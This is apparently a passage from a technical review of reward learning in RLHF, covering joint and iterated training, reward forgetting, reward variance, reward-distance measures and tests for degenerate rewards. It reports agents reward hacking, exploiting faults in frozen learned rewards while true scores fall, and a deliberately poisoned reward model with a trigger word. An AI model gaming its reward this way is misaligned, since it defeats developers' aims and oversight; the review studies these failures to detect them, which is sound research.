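In the earlier example where the reward model scores C at +5 instead of −5, the policy picks C about 98% of the time under the KL penalty, so people soon see C and can mark it down. The reward model gives A only a 1.8% chance of beating C, so when a person chooses A, the term μ − P in the weight update is 0.98. This is close to its maximum of 1, so the correction starts quickly.

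That requires a pair that compares C with something else. If both segments come from the current policy, only about 5% of pairs do this, and most of the others compare C with C. Taking one segment from older behaviour avoids this. People must also be able to see what is wrong with C in a short clip.

Now suppose C is the best behaviour, with a ground-truth reward of +5, but the reward model gives it −5. The policy picks C about once in 550 tries, so 700 comparisons (1,400 segments) would include C only two or three times. Without a KL penalty or another source of exploration, the policy might never pick C, and nobody would discover the mistake. Joint training is therefore much better at correcting rewards that are too high than rewards that are too low.

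In iterated RLHF, developers train a policy on a reward model, collect new comparisons from that policy and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) relates this loop to performative prediction, a theory of models that influence their own future data. A reward model is "performatively stable" if going through the loop again leaves it unchanged. A reward model that underrates a response can be stable if the policy never produces that response, so stability doesn't guarantee correctness.

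A theorem from that field guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the reward model changes the data only slightly. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. If option A's reward is 1.00 and option B's is 0.99, a policy without a penalty always picks A, but swapping the two rewards makes it always pick B.

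### What happens when feedback stops

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training. They halved the rate each time the agent's total training doubled, so each doubling brought roughly the same number of comparisons. To test whether spreading them out mattered, they collected them all at the beginning instead.

The resulting policies performed poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. Its rallies could go on indefinitely, repeating the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the ground-truth reward, because the agent's behaviour changed after the labels stopped. Clips from early in training presumably show many lost points and few won ones, which would teach the reward model to penalise losing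 points but not to reward winning them.

The experiment kept the number of labels the same but changed which behaviour they covered. The result is good evidence that people should judge later policies too, but it doesn't separate the value of those labels from the effects of training the reward and the policy together.

Ibarz and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of a changing reward from the effect of collecting labels throughout training. They trained agents on nine Atari games with human demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons labelled by a program. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run, which had learned from labels collected throughout training, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. If changes in the reward during joint training are a serious obstacle, the new agent should do better than the jointly trained ones because its reward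 stays fixed.

The frozen reward did not do significantly better than joint training in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because the agent found behaviours that raised the learned reward while the game score plummeted. The frozen reward model came from the best run, which should, if anything, have favoured it. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the same pattern during joint training, especially with noisy labels, but it was temporary. They found persistent reward hacking, in which an agent exploits faults in the reward, only when feedback had stopped.

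These results show that continuing feedback can produce a good policy without producing a good reward function. The comparisons corrected the reward in states the original policy visited, but a new agent could find errors elsewhere, as McKinney and colleagues' relearners later did. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, likewise points out that people can't close a loophole the agent finds after feedback has ended.

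Continuing feedback can also introduce errors. When people replaced the program as judges, they tended to prefer clips in which the Atari agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant to encourage progress, but their preferences created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating the rewarded behaviour without making progress. Feedback on progress relative to the current policy is useful at that moment, but the reward model learns it as a lasting measure of good behaviour.

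More recent work has found similar benefits from updating language models' rewards during training. *Cooper* (2025) trains the reward model alongside the policy on tasks where rules can identify correct answers with high precision, and reports less reward hacking. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes updating the reward model with an expert model's judgements of the latest policy's responses. The results were similar across a reasonable range of update intervals.

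But one round of retraining may not be enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that training on a fixed reward model for clinical counselling and creative writing kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. They had a language model inspect responses during training and write penalties for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seemed to encourage. The penalties allowed longer training with better results. The penalties still helped after they retrained the reward model on the discovered behaviours, which suggests that retraining left other faults or did not fully remove the known ones.

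### Four rounds of RLHF

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining with small language models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth. The learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the ground-truth model labelled the pairs. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model from the same base, and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

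They varied what each round kept from the previous ones:

| Kept from earlier rounds | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All; only the newest 1,000; 1,000 sampled from all rounds | Using all worked best, and sampling slightly beat using only the newest |
| Reward models | Newest only; average score; lowest score; average of the weights | Little difference among the smaller models, but average and lowest scores improved most with larger ones |
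| Starting policy | Original; latest; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point | Starting again from the original was most reliable |

When all comparisons were kept and the policy was restarted each round, the gap between learned and ground-truth rewards narrowed over time. In the first round, ground-truth scores fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth, scores stayed positive even at high divergence with every method of combining the comparisons. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four, whichever options were chosen.

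Keeping all the comparisons also meant training on more of them, 4,000 by the last round instead of 1,000. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the larger dataset may explain why this option worked best. However, a reward model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round's model, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Comparisons of the latest policy's responses evidently contained information that the first 1,000 lacked. Collecting 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses could show how much of the remaining advantage came from the amount of data.

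Comparing only average rewards also missed some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the learned and ground-truth rewards and compared their full distributions, which became less alike again as the policy moved far from its starting point. This happened in every round, but fastest in the first.

The starting policy made a surprising difference. When each round continued from the latest policy, training couldn't recover from overoptimisation, and the average ground-truth reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blended policy improved results on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Every round trained a new reward model, so this failure to recover can't be due to a reward network staying close to its early weights.

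Wolf and colleagues attribute it partly to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. That loss could also make the new comparisons less useful, since both responses in each pair came from the same policy and may be nearly identical. Christiano and colleagues had a similar concern in 2017. On Atari, they trained the reward model for 200 passes over its initial data before policy training began, to reduce the risk that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward.

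### When new labels overwrite an old reward

A reward model can also lose accuracy on behaviour it once scored correctly. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic reward forgetting in *FLoRA*. They studied robots that already had a working reward model and policy, and used a few new comparisons to change how the robots performed a task.

In the main example, a simulated robot arm could already close a drawer. The researchers fine-tuned its reward model on 200 program-labelled comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right over the left. The new reward model gave high rewards to only a narrow range of states. A policy trained on it avoided the left side but could fail to close the drawer, for example by pushing the table from the right instead.

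If both clips in a comparison show the drawer closing, the reward for closing it cancels out. The new labels can train the model to score the right side higher, but they provide no evidence that closing the drawer still matters. In a neural network, training on them changes weights that also help compute the other rewards, and without the old comparisons, the loss doesn't penalise damage to those rewards.

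The proposed remedy leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA.

If a layer has 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W₀ contains 65,536 numbers. In the experiments, B had 16 columns and A had 16 rows, so together they contain 8,192 adjustable numbers. B starts at zero, so the reward model initially behaves as before. This technique, called low-rank adaptation, limits the ways a few comparisons can change the reward.

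The table shows average returns on the original task, followed by returns for the new preference. Higher returns are better, so a negative return is better the closer it is to zero.

| Task and number of new comparisons | Fine-tuning on new data | Fine-tuning on old and new data | Low-rank correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 200 | 2,971 / −18 | 2,432 / −29 | 3,576 / −94 |
| Drawer, 400 | 3,412 / −10.7 | 3,663 / −3.0 | 4,622 / −3.9 |
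| Button, 200 | 210 / −22 | 1,035 / −4.9 | 1,044 / −13 |
| Button behind a wall, 200 | 393 / −18 | 952 / −6.6 | 1,134 / −14 |
| Two-legged walker, 50 | 328 / 722 | 561 / 826 | 482 / 633 |

In six simulated tasks, each run with two amounts of data, the low-rank correction always preserved more of the original return than fine-tuning on new data alone. Adding the old data also helped in 11 of the 12 cases, which supports the explanation that the reward model was forgetting. It did not help in the main example, the drawer task with 200 comparisons, though results there varied widely over five seeds. The low-rank correction also learned the new preference least well in that example, so it may have preserved the old behaviour partly by changing less.

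Tests on physical robots gave similar results. When a four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side, it succeeded in 65% of 20 trials with the low-rank correction and 10% with ordinary fine-tuning. A third method, which adds artificial training data, succeeded in 75% of trials but came close to a collision in 40%, compared with 10% for the low-rank correction.

Ordinary RLHF is less prone to this kind of forgetting because the reward model usually keeps training on every label collected so far. Marta and colleagues also changed what the robot was supposed to do, whereas later comparisons in an ordinary run are meant to clarify the same goal. The risk is greatest when developers adapt a finished reward model without access to its original data.

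### Can a reward model get stuck on early data?

Keeping the old labels creates the opposite risk, that the reward model overfits them. Suppose people label equal numbers of pairs in ten sessions, and the reward model makes one pass over all its labels after each session. It uses the first session's labels ten times and the last session's once, so the first session accounts for 18% of all training and the last for 2%. A reward model that has fitted the early labels too closely may struggle to learn from the later ones.

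Primacy bias is the term reinforcement learning researchers use for lasting damage from overfitting early experience. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in agents with hand-written rewards. These agents had a policy network and a value network, which estimates returns. In an extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million further steps.

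A second experiment tested whether poor performance came from the data or the learner. An agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly. A second agent, identical except for new random weights, then received all of the first agent's recorded experience. It improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the experience contained enough information, but the first agent's networks had failed to use it.

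As a simple remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights but kept the recorded experience. On robot tasks, this raised a trimmed average of the returns from 501 to 656 for agents given numerical inputs and from 569 to 762 for agents given images. Clearing the recorded experience at each reset made performance much worse.

Plasticity loss is a broader term for a network's declining ability to learn from new data. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparison with a fresh network:

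plasticity loss = loss of the old network after training on the new data − loss of a fresh network after the same training.

If the old network ends with a loss of 0.60 and the fresh one with 0.50, the plasticity loss is 0.10. Klein and colleagues list early overfitting as one of several problems associated with plasticity loss, along with growing weights, inactive units and unstable gradients.

It is uncertain whether primacy bias or plasticity loss affects reward models. A value network learns partly from its own estimates, so its errors can feed back into its training targets, whereas a reward model learns from fixed human labels. This difference matters because *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024), which repeated the test of excessive early training on a simpler task, focuses on value estimates that grow out of control. *MAD-TD* (2024) found no strong evidence of either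 problem on a standard set of robot tasks, and suggests that plasticity loss may be more common when agents can't keep all their past data.

Some evidence comes from networks that resemble reward models more closely. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (Qiao, Lyu and Li, 2023) studied agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Like a reward model, a world model learns from recorded examples and then guides the policy. Resetting the agent harmed performance, but resetting the world model improved it.

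The closest evidence about rewards themselves comes from reward trees, which calculate a reward through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an aircraft is below a certain altitude. In the experiments in Bewley and Lecue's *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021), the main failure was settling on a reward too early, after which further optimisation reduced true performance. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), Bewley, Lawry and Richards found that extending an existing tree preserved poor early solutions, so they regrew the tree at every update. These results may not apply to neural networks, which can in principle revise any of their weights, whereas early tests in a tree constrain every branch below them.

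Seven literature searches found no equivalent test on a neural reward model. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) studies primacy bias in image generators, but it resets units in the policy and value networks. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests resetting only the value network while keeping the reward unchanged. The reset improved on ordinary training, but by less than the full method did, so some of the benefit of retraining a reward model may come from resetting the value network at the same time.

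Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment would be easy to adapt. After a long run of joint training, researchers could train a new reward model from random weights on the same comparisons, then compare the policies that the two reward models produce. Tien and colleagues' 50 rounds would be a good first test. If the new reward model produced a much better policy, the original network had probably failed to learn from adequate data. If both policies were equally poor, the cause would more likely be the comparisons or the reward model's inputs.

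## How can a degenerate reward be detected?

That last experiment would require retraining both the reward model and the policy, which takes a lot of compute. Tests that need less compute can detect some degenerate rewards first. These range from counting correct predictions to examining the network's internal activity. A reward can pass any one of these tests and still train a bad policy.

### Held-out accuracy and benchmarks

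Measuring held-out accuracy takes minutes and needs only comparisons that the reward model wasn't trained on. High accuracy proves little about behaviour outside those comparisons, as the examples of C and the coloured cubes showed. Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between rewards, so it can't reveal reward collapse.

Public benchmarks test reward models on a wider range of material. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. A small set of questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", also tests whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right answers.

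They then checked whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it selects responses. One language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected.

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models, and the benchmark was a much poorer guide to those results. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised this to about 60 when they came from the same language model as the policy and had learned from the same prompts the policy trained on. Results were much worse when either the language model or the prompts differed. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores had such a mismatch and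 often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so their results would not show whether a policy improved and later collapsed.

Selecting responses with a reward model is a weaker test of it than training a policy on it. Selection can only return a response the starting model wrote, and picking the best of 16 shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policy training produced a KL divergence above 200. A policy that moves that far can produce responses unlike any in a benchmark.

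Other studies found that benchmark scores predict training results poorly. Among the best reward models tested in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's tendency to encourage longer answers mattered more than its benchmark score. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar benchmark scores, each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

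Better benchmarks may narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a much higher correlation with both selection and policy training than other benchmarks achieve. It covers responses that must suit a particular user, and it also evaluates the final responses by criteria tailored to that user, which may partly explain the higher correlation.

### Accurate rewards that barely vary

Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but policy training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and gives each response with a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Without a KL penalty, training changes the logit of response y at the rate

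π(y) · [r(y) − r̄],

where π(y) is the response's current probability and r̄ is the policy's current average reward. If all the responses that the policy is likely to give have nearly the same reward, the bracket is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes.

For example, suppose a policy gives a good response half the time, a fair one half the time, and a terrible one about once in a million tries. The table compares two reward models, with time in arbitrary units.

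| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the good response | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for the fair response | 0.98 | −1 |
| Reward for the terrible response | −1 | 0 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Variance over the policy's responses | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Time until the good response reaches 90% | 332 | 3.3 |

Both models' rewards run from −1 to 1, so putting them on the same overall scale doesn't help. The policy learns a hundred times more slowly from the accurate model because almost all of that model's range separates the terrible response from the other two. Dividing the rewards by their spread over the policy's own responses would fix the problem in this example, but in a real reward model it would also magnify any noise in the small gaps between rewards.

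*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. For a given prompt, reward variance is the average squared difference between the reward of each of the policy's own responses and their mean reward. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to this variance, averaged over prompts, to the power −⅓. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The result holds for both the learned reward and the ground-truth reward.

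One experiment tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a public reward model as the ground truth. Shrinking the gaps between ground-truth rewards without changing their order produced a reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, and ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, an ordinary reward model worked better than the ground truth, which had a variance of 0.26. With longer training, the gains from the ordinary models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

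After one pass, the gain in ground-truth reward correlated with variance at 0.83, with accuracy on the policy's own responses at −0.28, and with a combination of the two at 0.94. These figures come from about half a dozen reward models, including one built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as typical.

Reward variance is easy to measure because it requires no labels, only several scored responses to each prompt. But the result applies only to the policy that generated the responses, and high variance doesn't mean the reward is accurate. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in learned reward, but it was inaccurate, and the ground-truth reward didn't rise correspondingly.

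A reward with low variance isn't necessarily degenerate, since the best policy under it may be the one people want. But a policy trained on it for the usual amount of time can still look poor. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) may describe such a case. Its judges are models that check whether a science answer meets each item on a list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted total. GPT-4o labeled the judges' training data and also scored the final policies. The starting policy scored 0.232.

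| Judge's parameters | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The judge with the highest agreement trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges gave many of the policy's answers nearly the same extreme reward, so the policy had little difference in reward to learn from. They didn't test this explanation, for example by spreading out the larger judges' rewards and training again, so another difference between the judges could be responsible.

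Some reward model errors that lower accuracy can help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where the best response is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and the others −1. If the policy starts out giving these 1%, 30% and 69% of the time, then by the formula above, the mediocre response's logit grows 26 times as fast as the best one's. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response's logit grows.

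They used this analysis to modify accuracy so that a wrongly ordered pair doesn't count as an error if the rejected response's reward is below the policy's average, since training will usually make that response less likely anyway. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using another reward model as the ground truth. The modified accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground-truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

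### Measuring the distance to a known reward

In a simulation, researchers know the ground-truth reward and can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other would count harmless differences, such as potential shaping and scaling. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison).

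EPIC first converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The first term in the average contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second contributes Φ(s), which together cancel the shaping. The last term removes the remaining constants.

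The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

D = √[(1 − ρ) / 2].

The distance is 0 if the rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change its correlations, so EPIC ignores those differences too. For a language model that gives one response, the equivalent is to subtract each prompt's average score and correlate what remains.

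The choice of transitions can completely change the answer. In the feeding task, the correct reward was −|y| and the learned one behaved like y, where y is the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Since both depend only on where the spoon ends up, the first step subtracts a constant from each. The table shows the distance between them if positions are spread evenly over ten centimetres on either side of the mouth.

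| Positions compared | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All in front of the mouth | 1 | 0 |
| 98% in front, 2% behind | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Half in front, half behind | 0 | 0.71 |
| All behind the mouth | −1 | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called "Mirage" to demonstrate the same weakness. In their maze, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the ground truth reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it's higher than at the goal. They measured distances between reward functions using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two.

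| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than the reward learned from preferences on transitions from either the random policy or the expert policy, but a policy trained on Mirage fails. The random policy rarely reaches the area where Mirage is wrong, and the expert doesn't need to go there. A mixture of the two policies exposes the problem because it gets around the wall like the expert but also moves randomly.

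EPIC comes with a guarantee. If D is the distance between the ground truth and the learned reward, the best policy under the learned reward falls short of the best possible ground-truth return by at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the ground-truth reward. K is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy makes some transition more often than it occurs in the comparison set, so it resembles a coverage coefficient. The bound is loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, two returns can't differ by more than 2/(1 − γ) anyway, so the guarantee is useful only when D is below 1/(8K).

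A learned reward creates a further problem, because EPIC pairs states at random. Many of the resulting transitions are impossible, such as a household robot jumping across a room, and the reward model's output for them is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose a distance called DARD, which uses a model of the environment to draw states that could plausibly come next. The standard form becomes

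C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ follows from s and S″ follows from s′. The last term can still combine states that don't quite fit together, but they are usually close.

On a version of Reacher, a policy trained on a reward learned from numerical labels earned 82.3, while one trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 32.8. Using transitions from a random policy, EPIC measured the preference reward as slightly closer to the ground truth (a distance of 0.165 against 0.182), while DARD measured it as further away (0.064 against 0.050). DARD therefore ranked the two rewards correctly, but the difference was so small that it would hardly have warned anyone how much worse one policy would do. DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have similar rewards, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.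 And because it ignores impossible transitions, it loses EPIC's ability to detect errors that would matter if the environment changed.

*STARC* (2023) generalises these distances by allowing several methods for each step: removing shaping (with EPIC's method, DARD's or another), fixing the scale, and measuring the remaining difference.

All these distances need a reference reward, which RLHF lacks outside simulations. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods or on different data, reasoning that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. Disagreement is more useful for detecting degeneracy. If reward models fit the same preference comparisons equally well but are far apart on states that a policy could reach, the comparisons haven't determined the reward there. Agreement is weaker evidence because all the models may have learned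 the same mistake, such as rewarding a cube's colour.

### Inspecting the reward model

Inspecting a reward model can suggest what it relies on, even when there is no reference reward. One simple way is to score every token in the vocabulary, as Christian and colleagues did. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward responds to small changes in each part of the input, and then tested the resulting guesses with hand-made examples. Its reward models learned from numerical rewards instead of comparisons, which should have made the task easier.

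In one gridworld, the agent earned a reward of 1 for covering a goal square that could appear in either of two corners. The reward model received pictures from before and after each move, but a saliency map showed that it relied almost entirely on the later picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model gave a reward whenever no goal was visible, since the agent hides the goal by standing on it. When they erased the goal from the picture, the model gave a reward close to 1 even though the agent hadn't reached a goal. When they added a second goal, the reward for reaching the first fell to about 0.

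Despite this apparently serious fault, policies trained on the same reward in a world with two goals did almost as well as policies trained on the ground-truth reward. The rewards had changed, but reaching a goal still scored slightly higher than not reaching one. The reward would fail badly in a world with an object that erased all the goals, because the agent would learn to seek out that object.

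Michaud and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward model relied on the on-screen score. Hiding the score made the model's output much noisier, but a policy trained on that output still earned 540 points, or 58% of what a policy trained on the ground-truth reward earned under the same conditions. With the score visible, the corresponding figures were 712 points and 41%. Saliency maps can therefore show which features affect the reward, but not whether a change in the reward will alter the best policy.

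For text, a natural test is to change the wording without changing the meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the term "preference instability" to cases where the reward model orders a pair correctly but reverses the order after such a change. The experimenters produced reversals in three ways:

- They found the words with the most influence on the reward, had GPT-4o replace them with similar ones, and repeated this until the order flipped.
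- They added a warning to the better response and an assurance that it was helpful and safe to the worse one.
- They put a trigger word into the prompt of a reward model that someone had deliberately trained on poisoned data.

The search for harmful rewordings shows that reversals exist, but not how often ordinary rewording causes them. The added phrases are a less convincing test because a warning that a response may be misleading is new information, which some people would also take seriously.

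The experimenters then tested whether the reward model's internal activity could reveal these reversals. Each number in a network's hidden state usually mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the hidden state with a much larger set of features. Only a few are active at once, which tends to make each feature easier to interpret. The experimenters calculated how much each feature differed between the two responses in a pair, then used these differences to train a small classifier to distinguish original pairs from altered ones that had flipped the reward model's preference.

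The table gives the classifier's accuracy on a dataset about harmless responses, first using the raw hidden states and then using the autoencoder's features. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Reward model | Rewording | Added phrases | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama, 8 billion parameters | 50.9% → 94.6% | 68.9% → 93.9% | not applicable |
| Skywork, built on Qwen, 4 billion | 56.1% → 94.9% | 77.5% → 94.9% | not applicable |
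| Beaver, 7 billion | 54.1% → 92.1% | 78.8% → 95.5% | not applicable |
| Poisoned model, 7 billion | 51.4% → 92.7% | 73.6% → 98.2% | 54.3% → 92.7% |

On a second dataset, about truthfulness, classifiers using the autoencoder's features were 79% to 96% accurate on reworded pairs. Accuracy was lower than on the first dataset for every reward model except the poisoned one. Each classifier covers only one kind of change in one dataset, so the person using it has to know what to look for. The classifiers may also partly recognise GPT-4o's writing style. Including reworded pairs that didn't flip the preference would show whether the classifiers detect the reward model's mistake or only the rewording.

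Detecting a reversal was easier than correcting it. For the Llama-based model, a correction learned from the autoencoder's features restored the right order in 81% of pairs with added phrases but only 21% of reworded pairs on the first dataset. This test also misses a wrong reward that doesn't change with wording, such as a reward of +5 for C however people word it.

### Training new policies on the frozen reward

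The test that needs the most compute freezes the reward model and trains new policies on it, starting from the policy's original weights. If the sampler's good behaviour depended on earlier versions of the reward, the new policies may not match it, as happened with McKinney and colleagues' relearners on HalfCheetah.

In a maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues learned two reward functions from demonstrations. The policies trained alongside these rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as a policy trained on the ground truth, but new policies trained on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently adequate for the transitions the first policies made but not for those an untrained policy makes.

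A gap like this proves that the frozen reward and the training procedure together can't reliably reproduce the sampler's behaviour. The reward may still favour the right behaviour, and reinforcement learning may have failed to optimise it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that the result also depends on the learning algorithm and on randomness in the environment. Calculating both policies' returns under the frozen reward helps to separate these explanations.

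| New policy's learned return, compared with the sampler's | New policy's ground-truth return, compared with the sampler's | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | The reward ranks the worse policy higher, so the reward is wrong |
| Lower | Lower | Policy training missed a better policy under this reward; the reward may or may not be wrong |
| Higher | Higher | The reward passes this test |
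| Lower | Higher | The reward ranks the two policies wrongly, although the new policy turned out well |

When both returns are lower, training another set of policies on the ground-truth reward shows whether the algorithm can solve the task. If it can, the learned reward may give untrained policies too little guidance, or its variance may be too low for the amount of training. If further training on the frozen reward makes the sampler abandon good behaviour while its learned return rises, the reward has a false peak.

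Researchers need to train both the policy and the reward model with several seeds. Differences between policies trained on the same frozen reward model reflect the randomness of policy training. Testing whether the comparisons determine the reward also requires several reward models, because policies trained on a single one are all affected by its errors.

A reward can pass the retraining test and still be wrong about behaviour the new policies had no reason to try. If people rank three destinations from best to worst and the reward model swaps the last two, every well-trained policy still goes to the best one. Gleave and colleagues point out that if that destination later becomes unreachable, the policy will go to the worst one. They also describe two gridworld rewards that have the same best route when every move works as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, only one of the rewards makes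 a detour around a cliff worthwhile. Retraining in the original gridworld would miss this difference, but the EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27. Training the new policies in altered environments, with a wall moved or a route blocked, would expose some of these errors.

A language model trained on human preferences has no ground-truth return, so people have to compare the new policy's responses with the sampler's, which requires additional labels.

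## How can one cause be told apart from another?

A new policy's failure on a frozen reward is not enough to identify the cause. Suppose the policy keeps walking to the right-hand side of a grid, where the reward model has a false peak. The random starting weights may have put the peak there. They may also have put a higher peak on the left, so the first policy went left and nearly every recorded segment came from there. The query rule could then choose only among left-hand segments, and the comparisons never covered the right. Because the reward model uses the same weights for every state, long training on the left could also have raised the rewards on the right.

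Flat starting rewards, a few segments from the right or a shorter training run might each have prevented this failure, so it makes little sense to look for a single cause. A better approach is to change one factor, keep the others fixed and see how much the outcome changes. This is difficult in ordinary RLHF because changing an early factor also changes all the later ones. Starting weights influence early behaviour, which supplies the pool of segments for queries. The queries determine coverage, and coverage determines where overfitting will show.

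One cause can also hide another. Tien and colleagues tried several changes on the scratching robot, but it kept failing until they added the "scratched" input. None of the other changes was enough, though the other factors may still have contributed to the failures.

### What the experiments changed

The table lists the main experiments. "New policies" are ones trained on a finished reward.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | What the researchers measured |
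|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Kambhampati | Starting weights | Algorithm, settings and judge | Sampler |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Size of starting rewards; mix of experts | Number of comparisons | Match between reward and ground truth |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Comparisons | Accuracy; new policies |
| McKinney and colleagues | Sampler's training budget | Number of comparisons; random pairing | Sampler; new policies |
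| Hu and colleagues | Query rule | Number and timing of labels | Sampler |
| Yang and colleagues (*OPRIDE*) | Query rule | Recorded behaviour; number of labels | New policies |
| Adikari and colleagues | Exploration phase, wrong labels or number of labels | Rest of the method | Sampler |
| Zhu and colleagues | Smoothing of labels | Comparisons | Held-out loss; new policies |
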